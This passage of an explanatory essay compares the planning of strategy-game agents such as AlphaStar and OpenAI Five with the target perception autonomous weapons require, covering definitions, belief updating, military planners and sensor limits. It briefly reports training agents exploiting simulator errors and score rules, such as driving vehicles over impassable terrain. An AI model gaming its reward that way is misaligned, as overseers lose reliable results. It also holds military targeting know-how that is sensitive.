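# Autonomous weapons and the gap between game-trained planning and battlefield perception

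## Strategy games, autonomous weapons and the question between them

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Landmines and the radar-guided guns that warships use against incoming missiles are simple, older examples. Newer ones carry cameras and software trained to recognise military objects, and governments have argued for more than a decade over whether to restrict them. During the same period, AI agents learned to beat strong human players at strategy games in which armies scout, build and fight. People asked whether a program that wins such a game could also fight a war.

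People asked whether AlphaStar had military uses as soon as DeepMind, Alphabet's AI company, published its results on 30 October 2019. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a science-fiction video game in which each player commands one of three races, one human and two alien, gathers resources, builds colonies and fights in real time. Kahn (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2* that the program could defeat 99.8% of human players. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind thought that between 50 and 100 people in the world could still beat it. David Silver, another DeepMind scientist on the project, played down any military use. He said that company policy ruled out helping to develop military uses, and that the game's science-fiction setting was too far from real warfare for AlphaStar to have an immediate, direct military application.

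The game's setting matters less than whether a real commander or weapon could get the sort of information the game gives the program. A learning method that finds good moves for science-fiction armies could presumably find good moves for armoured brigades, if someone built the simulator and gave the program the same sort of information. Kahn paraphrases Silver's remark instead of quoting it, so Silver may have had more in mind than the science-fiction setting.

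The AI researcher Toby Walsh took a darker view of the same result, arguing in The Conversation that robots were already both fighting wars and planning them. He predicted that in 2020 Turkey would deploy drones on its border with Syria that would use computer vision to identify, track and kill people without human involvement. He called this terrible because computers have no moral capability to decide who lives or dies. He welcomed using computers to help generals plan if it meant fewer civilian deaths and less friendly fire, but he thought handing a general's full responsibilities to a machine went too far because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

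Neither Silver nor Walsh named perception as the obstacle. Silver pointed to the game's setting, and Walsh assumed that the drones' vision would work. Walsh's objections would still apply if that vision were perfect, because they concern who should decide and who answers for the decision. Kahn quotes Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist, on why StarCraft is so hard. Klein listed deciding under uncertainty, gathering information and modelling an opponent, but not telling a tank from a tractor, which StarCraft players do not have to do.

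### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), this includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they need no further input to attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text replaces "human operator" with "operator", though it still defines an operator as a person. A White House memorandum in 2026 ordered another update, so the wording may change again.

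The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for the UN talks on these weapons, explains that the American definitions are broad and do not depend on how sophisticated the technology is. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that landmines therefore qualify, along with missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar transmitters. A landmine's only sensor may be a pressure plate, so a weapon can be fully autonomous in the American sense while perceiving almost nothing.

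Britain's Ministry of Defence used to define autonomy far more narrowly. Its 2017 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition seems designed to make the declaration true. Britain has since loosened the definition, though it remains stricter than the American one. Lundgren and Wood make a related objection to scholarly definitions that require a weapon to change its own rules in the field, because nobody could test such a weapon properly. Its use would therefore be unlawful by definition, leaving nothing to debate. They propose starting from something close to the American wording and adding detail for each kind of system.

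The broad definition is also more useful for a question about perception, because it is based on selecting a target, and a machine must detect a target in some way before it can select it. A stricter definition would exclude most of the weapons for which recognition is a practical problem today.

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts, which has discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), settled near the American position. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September that 128 countries had accepted the group's text, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without a human operator intervening. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had already stated that a weapon can meet the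 definition even if a human set the parameters of its targets. Just before the group adopted the final version, its chair said that the definition applies when soldiers give the weapon a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects in that class to attack, according to a United Nations transcript. Soldiers can avoid this by picking out a specific group of targets themselves, such as one particular formation.

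That line matters here because it depends on whether the human or the machine recognises the target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the operator chooses a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the machine searches an area and compares its sensor data with a stored target profile. Human and machine both contribute to "selecting the target", so Sari wants definitions to consider how they divide the work.

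Autonomy is a matter of degree because that division can fall in many places. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) treat it as a spectrum of how far a system directs its own movement, sensing and attacks, and note that no accepted standard marks the point where a weapon becomes fully autonomous. The Pentagon classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets an operator has chosen. Policy can move a weapon along the spectrum with no change to the hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack, which makes the drone semi-autonomous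 in practice.

A delay can also change where a weapon falls on the spectrum. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is no longer clear that a human selected the targets, and it is much harder to know whether a given tank belonged to the formation.

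### Acting without access to the state

Suppose a drone is watching a hedge with a vehicle behind it, either a tank or a tractor. The *state* is the true situation, including what the vehicle is, where it is and which way it is moving. The drone receives only an *observation*, a grid of pixels with a warm patch among the leaves. *Perception* is the step from the pixels to an estimate of the state, such as "probably a tank, just left of the gate". The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions, such as attacking, flying on, circling for a better look or calling an operator.

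Mathematicians call this a partially observable decision problem. At each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ that depends on the state without fully revealing it, and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The policy never gets $s_t$ as an input. It has only the history

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and so it has the form $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. One way to use the history is to boil it down to a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability of each possible state given everything so far. After each action and each new observation the agent updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

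$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

Here $T$ is the probability that the world passes from state $s$ to state $s'$ after the action, and $O$ is the probability of getting that observation if the new state is $s'$.

Suppose that one vehicle in ten in the area is a tank and the rest are tractors. The drone's recognition software reports "tank" for 80% of the tanks and, wrongly, for 10% of the tractors. After one "tank" report, the probability that the vehicle is a tank is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. After a second, independent report, it is about 88%. The right action can therefore change after the second report, even though the two observations may be identical pixel for pixel, so the policy needs the history as well as the latest picture.

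That calculation depends heavily on the reports being independent. If the drone hovers in one spot and a branch looks like a gun barrel, the second report repeats the first mistake and adds almost nothing. The drone would learn more by flying round the hedge, which is worth doing for the information alone. If the vehicle drives off while the drone is turning, the earlier reports are out of date. The term $T$ accounts for this, provided somebody knows roughly how vehicles in the area move.

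The deeper problem is that the drone needs the right error rates. Suppose its makers measured the 10% on open ground, but behind hedges the software mistakes 30% of tractors for tanks. Two reports of a tank then justify only about 44% confidence, while the drone, still using the 10% figure, calculates 88%. Its arithmetic is correct, but it would attack a target that is probably not a tank. Better planning alone cannot fix this, because the planner uses the wrong error rate. A cautious policy can reduce the harm by requiring more looks from more angles, but these take time and expose the drone to enemy fire.

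StarCraft II is also partially observable. Kahn notes that players see only the parts of the map they have scouted, and only a small portion of the whole at one time. This is one reason computer scientists thought the game closer to real life than chess or Go, where both players see the whole board. But the uncertainty Kahn describes is about places players have not looked, whereas the drone at the hedge cannot identify something already in its view.

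### Planning, steering and recognising

The phrase "military AI" lumps together at least three jobs, and Walsh's article moves between two of them within a few paragraphs. One is planning a campaign, which means deciding which forces go where, in what order and with what supplies. Computers have long helped with this. Walsh recalls that the US military used AI scheduling tools to plan the build-up of forces before the 1991 Gulf War, and that a general told him the savings had matched everything spent on AI research until then. He also mentions Eurisko, a program that in 1981 won the US championship of Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of 100 ships, and won again the next year after the organisers had rewritten the rules to stop it. A program can design a fleet on paper without perceiving anything, and it can schedule an army's own ships and aircraft from the army's records.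 Planning against an enemy also requires finding out where the enemy is.

Controlling a vehicle is a different task. An autopilot or a drone-racing system has to turn measurements of speed, attitude and position into commands to motors or control surfaces many times a second. Much of the information it needs is about the vehicle itself, and onboard instruments can often supply it. The physics can leave little room for error, but it involves no deliberate disguise.

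Recognising a target means working out from sensor data what something is, when it belongs to someone else and may be hiding. An autonomous weapon has to do this on board, or at least without a person checking the answer. Sari distinguishes such weapons from decision-support systems, which give commanders assessments and recommendations but apply no force themselves. A headquarters has far more computing power than a drone can carry. Sari therefore expects autonomous weapons, for the foreseeable future, to do only a few tasks near the end of the targeting process, such as comparing a candidate object with a target profile that someone else has defined.

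The kind of planning that AlphaStar made famous is therefore mostly a job for headquarters, and AlphaStar tells us little about target recognition, which a weapon cannot avoid. The boundary between planning systems and weapons may blur. Just Security describes Scale AI's plans for "agentic warfare", in which AI systems turn incoming data into proposed courses of action for commanders, and says it is unclear where these would fall under the Pentagon's definitions. Such a planner would still depend on a person or another system having recognised the targets correctly.

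None of this establishes that perception is what limits autonomous weapons. That claim could be wrong because recognition is already good enough for the targets militaries most want to hit, especially if those targets are loud, hot or far from civilians. It could also be wrong because agents that plan and steer very well in a simulator fail in a real aircraft, even when they are told exactly where everything is.

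## What strategy agents are given to see

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are the best-known agents to have beaten professional players at video games of scouting, ambush and attack. Software inside the game sent each agent the type, owner and position of every visible unit, so neither had to identify units from images of the screen. In such a game, the drone at the hedge would have received the label "tractor" as part of that data.

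### AlphaStar

At each step of a StarCraft II match, AlphaStar received an overview map and a list of units. According to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the list contained the agent's own units and any enemy units they could see, with attributes such as each unit's type and health.

A neural network turned the list into orders. Its transformer compared every unit on the list with every other, much as a language model compares words in a sentence. Its long short-term memory (LSTM) carried information forward from earlier steps, so an enemy army that was no longer visible could still affect what the agent did next. The network then built each order in parts, choosing the kind of action, the units to carry it out, the target, and how long to wait before acting again. There were about 10<sup>26</sup> possible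 orders at each step.

The network first learned to predict what human players had done in a large collection of recorded games, and this alone put it above 84% of human players. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the agent played games and the training program adjusted the network to make winning more likely. The simplest way to find opponents is self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. Self-play brings quick progress, but if strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an agent can keep beating its latest version without getting any better overall. DeepMind therefore built a league. The main agents played against themselves and against earlier versions of every player, while other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Twelve agents trained for 44 days, and the league accumulated almost 900 different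 players.

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on the game's public matchmaking service, where it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these anonymous matches did not directly measure whether an opponent who played AlphaStar repeatedly could learn to exploit it.

According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an earlier version of the agent beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. It read the attributes of all visible units across the whole map at once, as if the view were zoomed out. A human has to move a camera around the map and decide what to look at, and DeepMind then trained a version that had to do the same. The new version was almost as strong on the company's internal ratings, although MaNa beat a prototype that had trained for seven days. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better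 decisions and not through its interface. That seems fair, since a single loss by a half-trained prototype is weak evidence against it.

The camera changed which facts the agent received, but did not make it recognise anything. In the final version, the list still included visible enemy units outside the camera's view, with some of their attributes removed. In *AlphaStar*, a thesis by one of the agent's developers, Choi (2020) discusses such restrictions mainly as a matter of fairness and of keeping the game intact, since an agent that plays chess with pieces that can move anywhere is no longer playing chess. Choi also says that researchers use games because they can work on important AI problems without building a robot or coping with the limited time a robot has to learn.

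### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five made a decision every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 per match.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that the agent received about 16,000 values from the game engine at each of these steps, including the positions and health of units. They did not use the pixels on the screen because they wanted to study strategic planning and high-level decisions, not visual processing. They also say that drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times more computing power. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* calls the decision somewhat controversial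 and notes that it spared the agent tasks such as searching the map for its teammates and estimating how far away an enemy was.

Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent saw all of this information at every step, whereas a human has to click around to find it. They do not think this biased the comparison with human players much. They may be right, but even a fair contest with a human would not show that the agent is ready for a battlefield, because the human also gets a clean picture of the game and can recognise a hero at a glance.

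Five copies of one neural network, each with about 159 million parameters, controlled the five heroes. The copies received almost identical observations because Dota 2 shares everything one hero sees with the whole team. In effect, the game gave them an instant communications network that no enemy could jam.

OpenAI Five learned without recordings of human games, and its heroes wandered aimlessly at first. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and the other 20% against older versions, which helped guard against the circular progress described above. GamesBeat reported that it played 180 years' worth of games per day. Training lasted ten months, and in April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

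OpenAI had simplified the game, however. OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes that players normally choose from. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items. The developers also removed several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time.

### Fog of war and false reports

Both games hide much of the map behind a "fog of war", which covers every area that no friendly unit can see. The fog makes the agent's list incomplete, but the list hardly ever contains false entries. If it shows an enemy tank at a certain spot, the tank is almost always there.

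A drone's camera and software may miss a tank, mistake a boulder or a tractor for one, or count the same vehicle twice.

The difference matters more than it may seem. Let $p$ be the proportion of vehicles in an area that are tanks, $h$ the probability that the system reports "tank" when the vehicle is one, and $f$ the probability that it reports "tank" when the vehicle is something else. After one report, the probability that the vehicle really is a tank is

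$$P(\text{tank} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}.$$

Fog of war lowers $h$ but leaves $f$ at zero. When $f$ is zero, the expression equals 1, however rare tanks are and however often the system misses them, so one report in a game is enough to be certain that a tank is there. For the drone at the hedge, where $f$ was 0.1, a report gave a probability of only 47%. If one vehicle in a thousand were a tank, the same report would give less than 1%.

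Training only on true reports does not teach an agent to recognize when a report might be false. The agent learns to scout places it has not seen, but not to recheck objects already on its list. Designers could fix some of this by adding false reports to the training games. A network with memory, such as AlphaStar's LSTM, could then learn to wait for confirmation. The designers would still have to choose realistic error rates, and a real detector's error rates change with its surroundings.

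Games can show players false information. StarCraft II lets one race create hallucinated units that look real to the opponent but do no damage, and Dota 2 has illusions, which are fake copies of heroes. Berner and colleagues at OpenAI removed some items that create illusions from Dota 2 because controlling several units at once would have added technical complexity. This also removed one of the game's main sources of false information.

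Human players also deceive each other by using real units to suggest a false plan. A player might parade a few soldiers in front of an enemy base while the main army goes round the back. AlphaStar had to deal with tricks like this, so its training did include deception about intentions. A military decoy works earlier, by putting a false entry on the list of units the agent receives.

StarCraft II also gives every unit an identification number, so if a tank disappears behind a hill and comes out on the other side, the agent does not have to work out whether it is the same one. The brigade whose drones arrive after the tanks have scattered has to match each tank it finds to those seen earlier.

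### How people beat OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five could be beaten even though it had accurate information. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could exploit its earlier one-on-one bot, but it did not know how vulnerable the five-hero version was, so it opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days in April 2019, in an event called the Arena.

OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. The total includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, often because they were losing. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, still about 99%. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 games between them. GamesBeat reported that the first human victory came after 459 games, and that one team won ten.

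According to the gaming site ONE Esports, that team won its ten games in a row by consistently "split-pushing", which means attacking buildings in different parts of the map at once instead of gathering for one large fight. This makes sense as a counter-strategy, because Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, said nobody had found the sort of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. Split-pushing may not have been easy, but it worked repeatedly, and a determined enemy would have more than four days to look for a similar method.

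Other weaknesses had appeared earlier. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, describes a match in which OpenAI let the audience choose the agent's heroes. The audience picked a poor combination, and the agent stuck to its usual tactics even though they didn't suit these heroes. The researchers also had to modify the network and continue training whenever the developers of Dota 2 changed the rules or OpenAI added a feature to the agent. They called this process "surgery" and did it more than 20 times in ten months.

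These failures suggest that perception is not the only thing holding such agents back. The game engine correctly reported every visible hero in all 42 lost games. The failure was in the agent's strategy, or in its ability to change strategy when it met something unfamiliar.

### A simulator and an agreed score

Games also provide a simulator that can run millions of battles and a score that both sides accept, which wars do not. In the first AlphaStar league, according to DeepMind, each agent experienced up to 200 years of StarCraft. No army could collect nearly that much experience, so a policy that needs it has to learn almost entirely from simulated battles.

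A simulator also has a complete record of the game, including what is hidden from the agent, which can be very useful during training. AlphaStar's training program used a second network to estimate how likely the agent was to win from a given position, and this network received the opponent's hidden information as well as the agent's own. The finished agent played without the opponent's hidden information. In a smaller experiment that Vinyals and colleagues ran against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents trained without the opponent's information. Someone training an agent on records of real battles would often not know where the enemy had been.

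Recorded human games also mattered. In another of these smaller experiments, AlphaStar reached a rating of 1,540 with full use of human data but only 149 without any, below the 418 of the easiest opponent built into the game. OpenAI Five did not need human recordings, but it had a simplified game and an enormous amount of self-play to make up for them.

Agents trained with the same methods will exploit a simulator's mistakes. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes an early agent at the US Army Research Laboratory that discovered it could drive armoured vehicles across terrain where real ones would get stuck. Such tricks raise the score in training, and the researchers say people often notice them only when they examine the agent's behaviour afterwards.

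To train an agent to win, researchers have to define winning as a numerical score. The Army researchers gave their agent 10 points for each unit that crossed a dry river valley and 10 for each enemy unit it destroyed. They subtracted 10 for each unit that retreated and 10 for each unit it lost. Under these rules, an agent that loses two companies to destroy three enemy ones gains 10 points. Goecks and colleagues worry that their agents would sacrifice forces whenever doing so raised the final score, which a human commander might not accept. They could increase the penalty for losses, but then they would have to balance it against every other goal.

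A German team had similar trouble in *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025). They started with a simple score for capturing a target and keeping units alive, then added rewards for following a commander's plan. The scoring code grew to more than 200 lines, and they found it hard to understand or predict. They eventually dropped the extra rewards and instead blocked any action that broke the plan.

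Some writers therefore see the closed world of games as a serious obstacle in its own right. Scharre argues that game agents are superior at command and control because they make better use of the same information and units that human players have. But he thinks their brittleness would be a major handicap in war, where an enemy can act outside any set of rules. A RAND study summarised by Goecks and colleagues compared ten games with ten military command tasks. It similarly concluded that the real tasks are very different from most of the games, mainly because games have fixed, well-defined rules that agents regularly exploit.

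Berner and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that their methods could solve any two-team contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the contest can run in parallel. War meets neither condition, because both sides can lose and nobody has a simulator accurate enough to stand in for real combat.

This may well limit an agent more than perception does when the job is planning a campaign. A headquarters can spend hours checking reports of enemy positions, but nobody can define a complete score for a campaign or predict everything the enemy might invent. A single weapon has a narrower task and a clearer measure of success: whether it hit the right kind of object. Perception is a much larger part of that task, and there is less time to check what the weapon has perceived.

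The two obstacles also overlap. A simulator for training weapons has to imitate sensor errors as well as vehicle movement. If its radar never produces a false report, the agent will learn to trust its inputs too much, as it would in StarCraft.

### Agents that play from the screen

Some agents do learn from pixels. In 2013 researchers trained a network to play Atari games directly from the screen, and agents later reached human level in a three-dimensional first-person shooter. Google DeepMind presented two much more capable agents in 2025. Dreamer 4 learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, using raw pixels as input and controlling the mouse and keyboard. SIMA 2, built on the company's Gemini model, also works from the screen and follows instructions in many three-dimensional games.

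These agents show that one system can both see and plan, so game agents are not limited to working from lists of units. They also suggest that OpenAI's second reason for avoiding pixels reflected the limits of its budget and hardware at the time.

A rendered screen is still much easier to interpret than a battlefield. Every tank of a given type in StarCraft II comes from the same digital model and is marked in its owner's colours. The game's designers made units easy to tell apart because players need to recognise their own army to enjoy the game. An agent can also train on unlimited images from the same program that produces the images it will be tested on. Players can hide their units but cannot change how an opponent's computer draws them, whereas a soldier can cover a real tank with a net or a layer of mud.

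SIMA 2 is the best evidence against this, because it can carry out tasks in games it did not train on, which suggests that its vision transfers from one setting to another. But those games were also made for people to see and understand, whereas armies design their vehicles, as far as they can, to be hard to see and recognize.

The word "image" can also make an agent's task sound harder than it was. The Army agent described by Goecks and colleagues received 20 small images at each step, each a grid of 64 by 64 cells. These were "feature layers" rather than pictures of a landscape. In each layer, the game engine marks one property, such as the type of unit in each cell or the side it belongs to. The agent's network processed the layers with techniques also used on photographs, but the game engine had already identified what was in each cell.

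### From the game map to military planning

Military researchers soon adopted the design, and most kept its inputs as well. At a NATO meeting in 2021, Thomas Doll, a German army officer, and colleagues presented work on using AlphaStar's techniques to support military decision-makers. Their simulator, ReLeGSim, models battles between battalions, each made up of several companies. Möbius and colleagues developed it further to test operational plans. An officer places the units on a map, sets the objectives and draws arrows for the attacks. AI agents then fight the battle many times, and the software produces heatmaps showing where the fighting concentrates and where the plan is weak.

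The agent's network closely resembles AlphaStar's. It uses transformers to process tables of the units on both sides, and an LSTM for memory. It also receives a picture of the terrain and some general information about the battle. A person or a scenario file supplies the starting positions, and the simulator then keeps the tables up to date. Training began with one attacker and no defenders and worked up to seven units on each side, which took 12 days on a single graphics card and 60 processors. Blocking forbidden actions worked better than penalising them. Möbius and colleagues leave open whether the agents can handle unfamiliar settings. Even a well-trained agent can only find the weak points of the battle it has been given, so if the enemy's reserve is in a different valley from the one in the tables, the heatmap may highlight the wrong points.

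US Army researchers used StarCraft II itself. They redrew the game's map to resemble a real desert area, replaced its science-fiction units with standard military symbols, and adjusted speeds and weapon ranges to match. In the scenario, TigerClaw, a brigade attacks across a dry river valley. The game engine gave the agent the units' positions. After training on 8,000 simulated battles, the agent scored slightly better than a human player and lost fewer units. The result is modest because the comparison involved one human playing ten battles, and the opponent was a computer player that followed hand-written rules.

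The researchers also built TigerClaw in OpSim, a military simulator that connects to software the Army uses in its command posts. OpSim limits what each unit can see according to its sensors, and gives the agent a count or list of the "perceived" enemies as one of 17 inputs. The agent trained on 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours. Compared with a commander program based on military doctrine, it cut its own side's average losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised the enemy's from 5.4 to 8.4. It did so by fighting only with its most lethal units, the companies equipped with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and keeping more vulnerable units away from the enemy. The improvement was larger than in StarCraft, but the agent was compared with a rule-based program, not an experienced officer.

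Language models removed the need for all that training. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo passages of military doctrine and a description of TigerClaw, and asked it to write a "course of action", the Army's term for an outline plan. It produced one within seconds, whereas an earlier learning agent had needed 112,000 simulated battles to master the same scenario. A commander can correct the plan in ordinary language, for example by asking for both aircraft units to attack the enemy's aircraft.

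Here the game supplied even more information than AlphaStar had received. The prompt listed every unit in the scenario with its type, its exact coordinates and whether it was friendly or hostile, so the planner started with no fog of war. A typical entry labeled a unit "Mechanized infantry" and "Hostile". The lists contained only the two opposing forces, so the planner never had to determine whether a vehicle was civilian. Most of the enemy units moved to fixed defensive positions and stayed there.

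Goecks and Waytowich tested five plans from each version of the system in ten simulated battles per plan. Even without human corrections, the plans scored higher on average than those of all earlier AI systems. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert. It also lost more of its own units than the other systems did, probably because it issued one set of orders at the start and could not adjust them, whereas the human expert could give new orders throughout the battle. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one would probably plan better, but it would still depend on the list.

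One version of COA-GPT also received a satellite image with the positions of both forces already marked, so it did not have to find them itself. Before any human corrections, this version only matched the earlier AI systems, while the text-only version outperformed them. The image may have added little to the coordinates, or the 2024 model may have processed it poorly. After corrections, the image version also outperformed the earlier systems.

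The US Air Force is testing AI planners with its own personnel in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They concern battle management, the work of deciding which aircraft or other forces should handle each problem. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reported that AI systems had produced thousands of solutions to the problems they were set, according to Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team responsible. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a related experiment. In September, Edwards (2026) covered the latest DASH round in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

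Producing thousands of solutions is impressive if speed is the problem, but we cannot tell from that number how many would have worked or whether they were based on an accurate picture of the battle. Battle managers normally work from radar tracks and reports compiled by other people and systems, and in an exercise the organisers presumably provide these as part of the scenario. A faster planner is useful if that information is right, but otherwise it will produce bad options faster and staff will have less time to notice.

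Military interest in such tools keeps growing. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first wargame experiment with AI in November 2025 to find out whether people and AI could work together in wargames (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *From Strategy to Code*, 2025). A year later, a senior US Air Force official predicted that AI would transform wargames (Losey, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, 2026). Wargames suit these agents well because the organisers know where every unit is.

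The German researchers now plan to use their system for swarms of drones. At a headquarters, an officer can fill in the table of enemy units and correct it when new reports arrive. If a drone loses its radio link, its own software must fill in the table from whatever its sensors pick up.

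## From sensor signal to identified target

To fill in that table, the drone's software has to do several jobs that a game engine makes unnecessary. *Automatic target recognition* (Schachter, 2020) describes a system that turns a stream of sensor data into a list of the targets it has found. Each entry gives at least the object's position in the image, its position on a map, one or more classifications, and an estimated probability for each classification. AlphaStar's list held much the same information, apart from the probabilities.

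Producing such a list takes roughly seven steps, though designers often merge some of them or change their order.

| Step | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, heat or radar echoes | An image or other measurements | Blur, noise, a target out of view |
| Detection | An image | Boxes around possible targets | Missing a tank, or boxing a boulder |
| Classification | The pixels in one box | A kind of object, with a probability | Calling a tractor a tank |
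| Identification | The same pixels, plus radio replies or other clues | A model, or a side in the war | Taking a friendly tank for an enemy one |
| Tracking | Detections from successive images | One track per object | Swapping two vehicles, or splitting one in two |
| Locating | Position in the image, range, and the drone's own position and attitude | Map coordinates | Putting a vehicle in the wrong field |
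| Combining sensors | Reports from several sensors | One shared picture | Counting one vehicle twice |

A tank that the detector misses never reaches the classifier, so designers often set the detector to report anything that might be a target and let a later stage reject the false alarms. Tech Briefs describes such a recogniser, developed for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Its first stage was meant to catch every target but also picked up many false ones, and a neural network then rejected most of those. Other detectors, such as the YOLO family that began in 2016, use a single network to draw boxes around objects and classify them.

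Even a very simple detector relies on assumptions about the enemy. One method for thermal images compares the average brightness inside a small window with the brightness around it. Schachter found that a version that detected only objects hotter than their surroundings did well on test images, but notes that it would have done worse if more of the targets had been cold. A version that accepted any difference, hot or cold, scored lower on the same images but was less likely to miss a cold target, such as a tank that had stood all night with its engine off.

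Identification can be impossible however good the software is. Many military vehicles differ only in the chassis or only in what is mounted on it, so if a hedge hides the part that differs, they can't be told apart in the image. Even knowing the exact model may not show whose vehicle it is, since opposing armies can use the same one, as Russia and Ukraine do with the T-72 tank.

When a drone locates a target, small errors in angle produce position errors that grow with distance. If the drone misjudges its camera's direction by one degree, its estimate of where an object 1 km away is can be off by about 17 m to one side. The range error can be far larger. With the same one-degree error, a drone flying 100 m above flat ground that calculates range from its viewing angle alone would be wrong by at least 150 m. A laser rangefinder mostly solves this, but it adds weight and the enemy may detect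 its beam. Range also matters for classification because it gives the object's size, without which, as Schachter puts it, the software cannot tell a hummingbird from a helicopter.

### Cameras, thermal imaging and radar

An ordinary camera is cheap and gives fine detail by day, but it fails in darkness, fog and smoke. A thermal camera works at night because it detects the heat objects give off, but the same vehicle can look quite different in a thermal image depending on whether its engine, wheels or heaters have been running. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) reports that thermal researchers have worked separately on ground vehicles, aircraft and ships, without a common framework. Good results on one type of target may therefore not predict performance on another.

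In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a moving aircraft or satellite sends out pulses and combines the echoes into an image, as though it had a much larger antenna. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that this works in nearly all weather and light, but produces images full of grainy speckle. Tall objects appear to lean over, and moving ones smear. A small change in viewing angle can change which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, so two images of the same tank may have little in common. Networks trained on photographs therefore don't transfer easily to radar.

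Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. A daylight camera and a thermal camera pointed at the same hedge will both miss whatever the leaves cover. Schachter explains that target recognisers seldom combine classifiers by multiplying their probabilities, because any one classifier could then rule out a target on its own. If the thermal classifier puts the probability of a tank at zero because the engine is cold, the combined probability is also zero, however high the other classifiers' probabilities are.

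### How many pixels a target needs

At a distance of 1 km, a camera with a 30-degree field of view covers an arc of about 524 m. If its image is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 0.27 m, and a 7 m vehicle seen from the side spans about 26 pixels. Many detectors shrink their input to save computing time. In an image shrunk to 640 pixels wide, the same vehicle spans only about 9 pixels.

How much can anyone tell from 9 pixels? John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, proposed a rule in 1958 that engineers still use. He measured detail in "cycles", each a pair of one light and one dark line, which takes at least two pixels. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give the number of cycles that people needed across a target to succeed half the time: 1.0 to detect it, 4.0 to recognise its class (a tank or a jeep, say) and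 6.4 to identify which member of the class it was. A later formula extends this to other probabilities. If $N$ is the number of cycles across the target and $N_{50}$ the number needed for a 50% chance, then given unlimited time the chance of success is

$$P_\infty = \frac{(N/N_{50})^E}{1+(N/N_{50})^E}, \qquad E = 2.7 + 0.7\,\frac{N}{N_{50}}.$$

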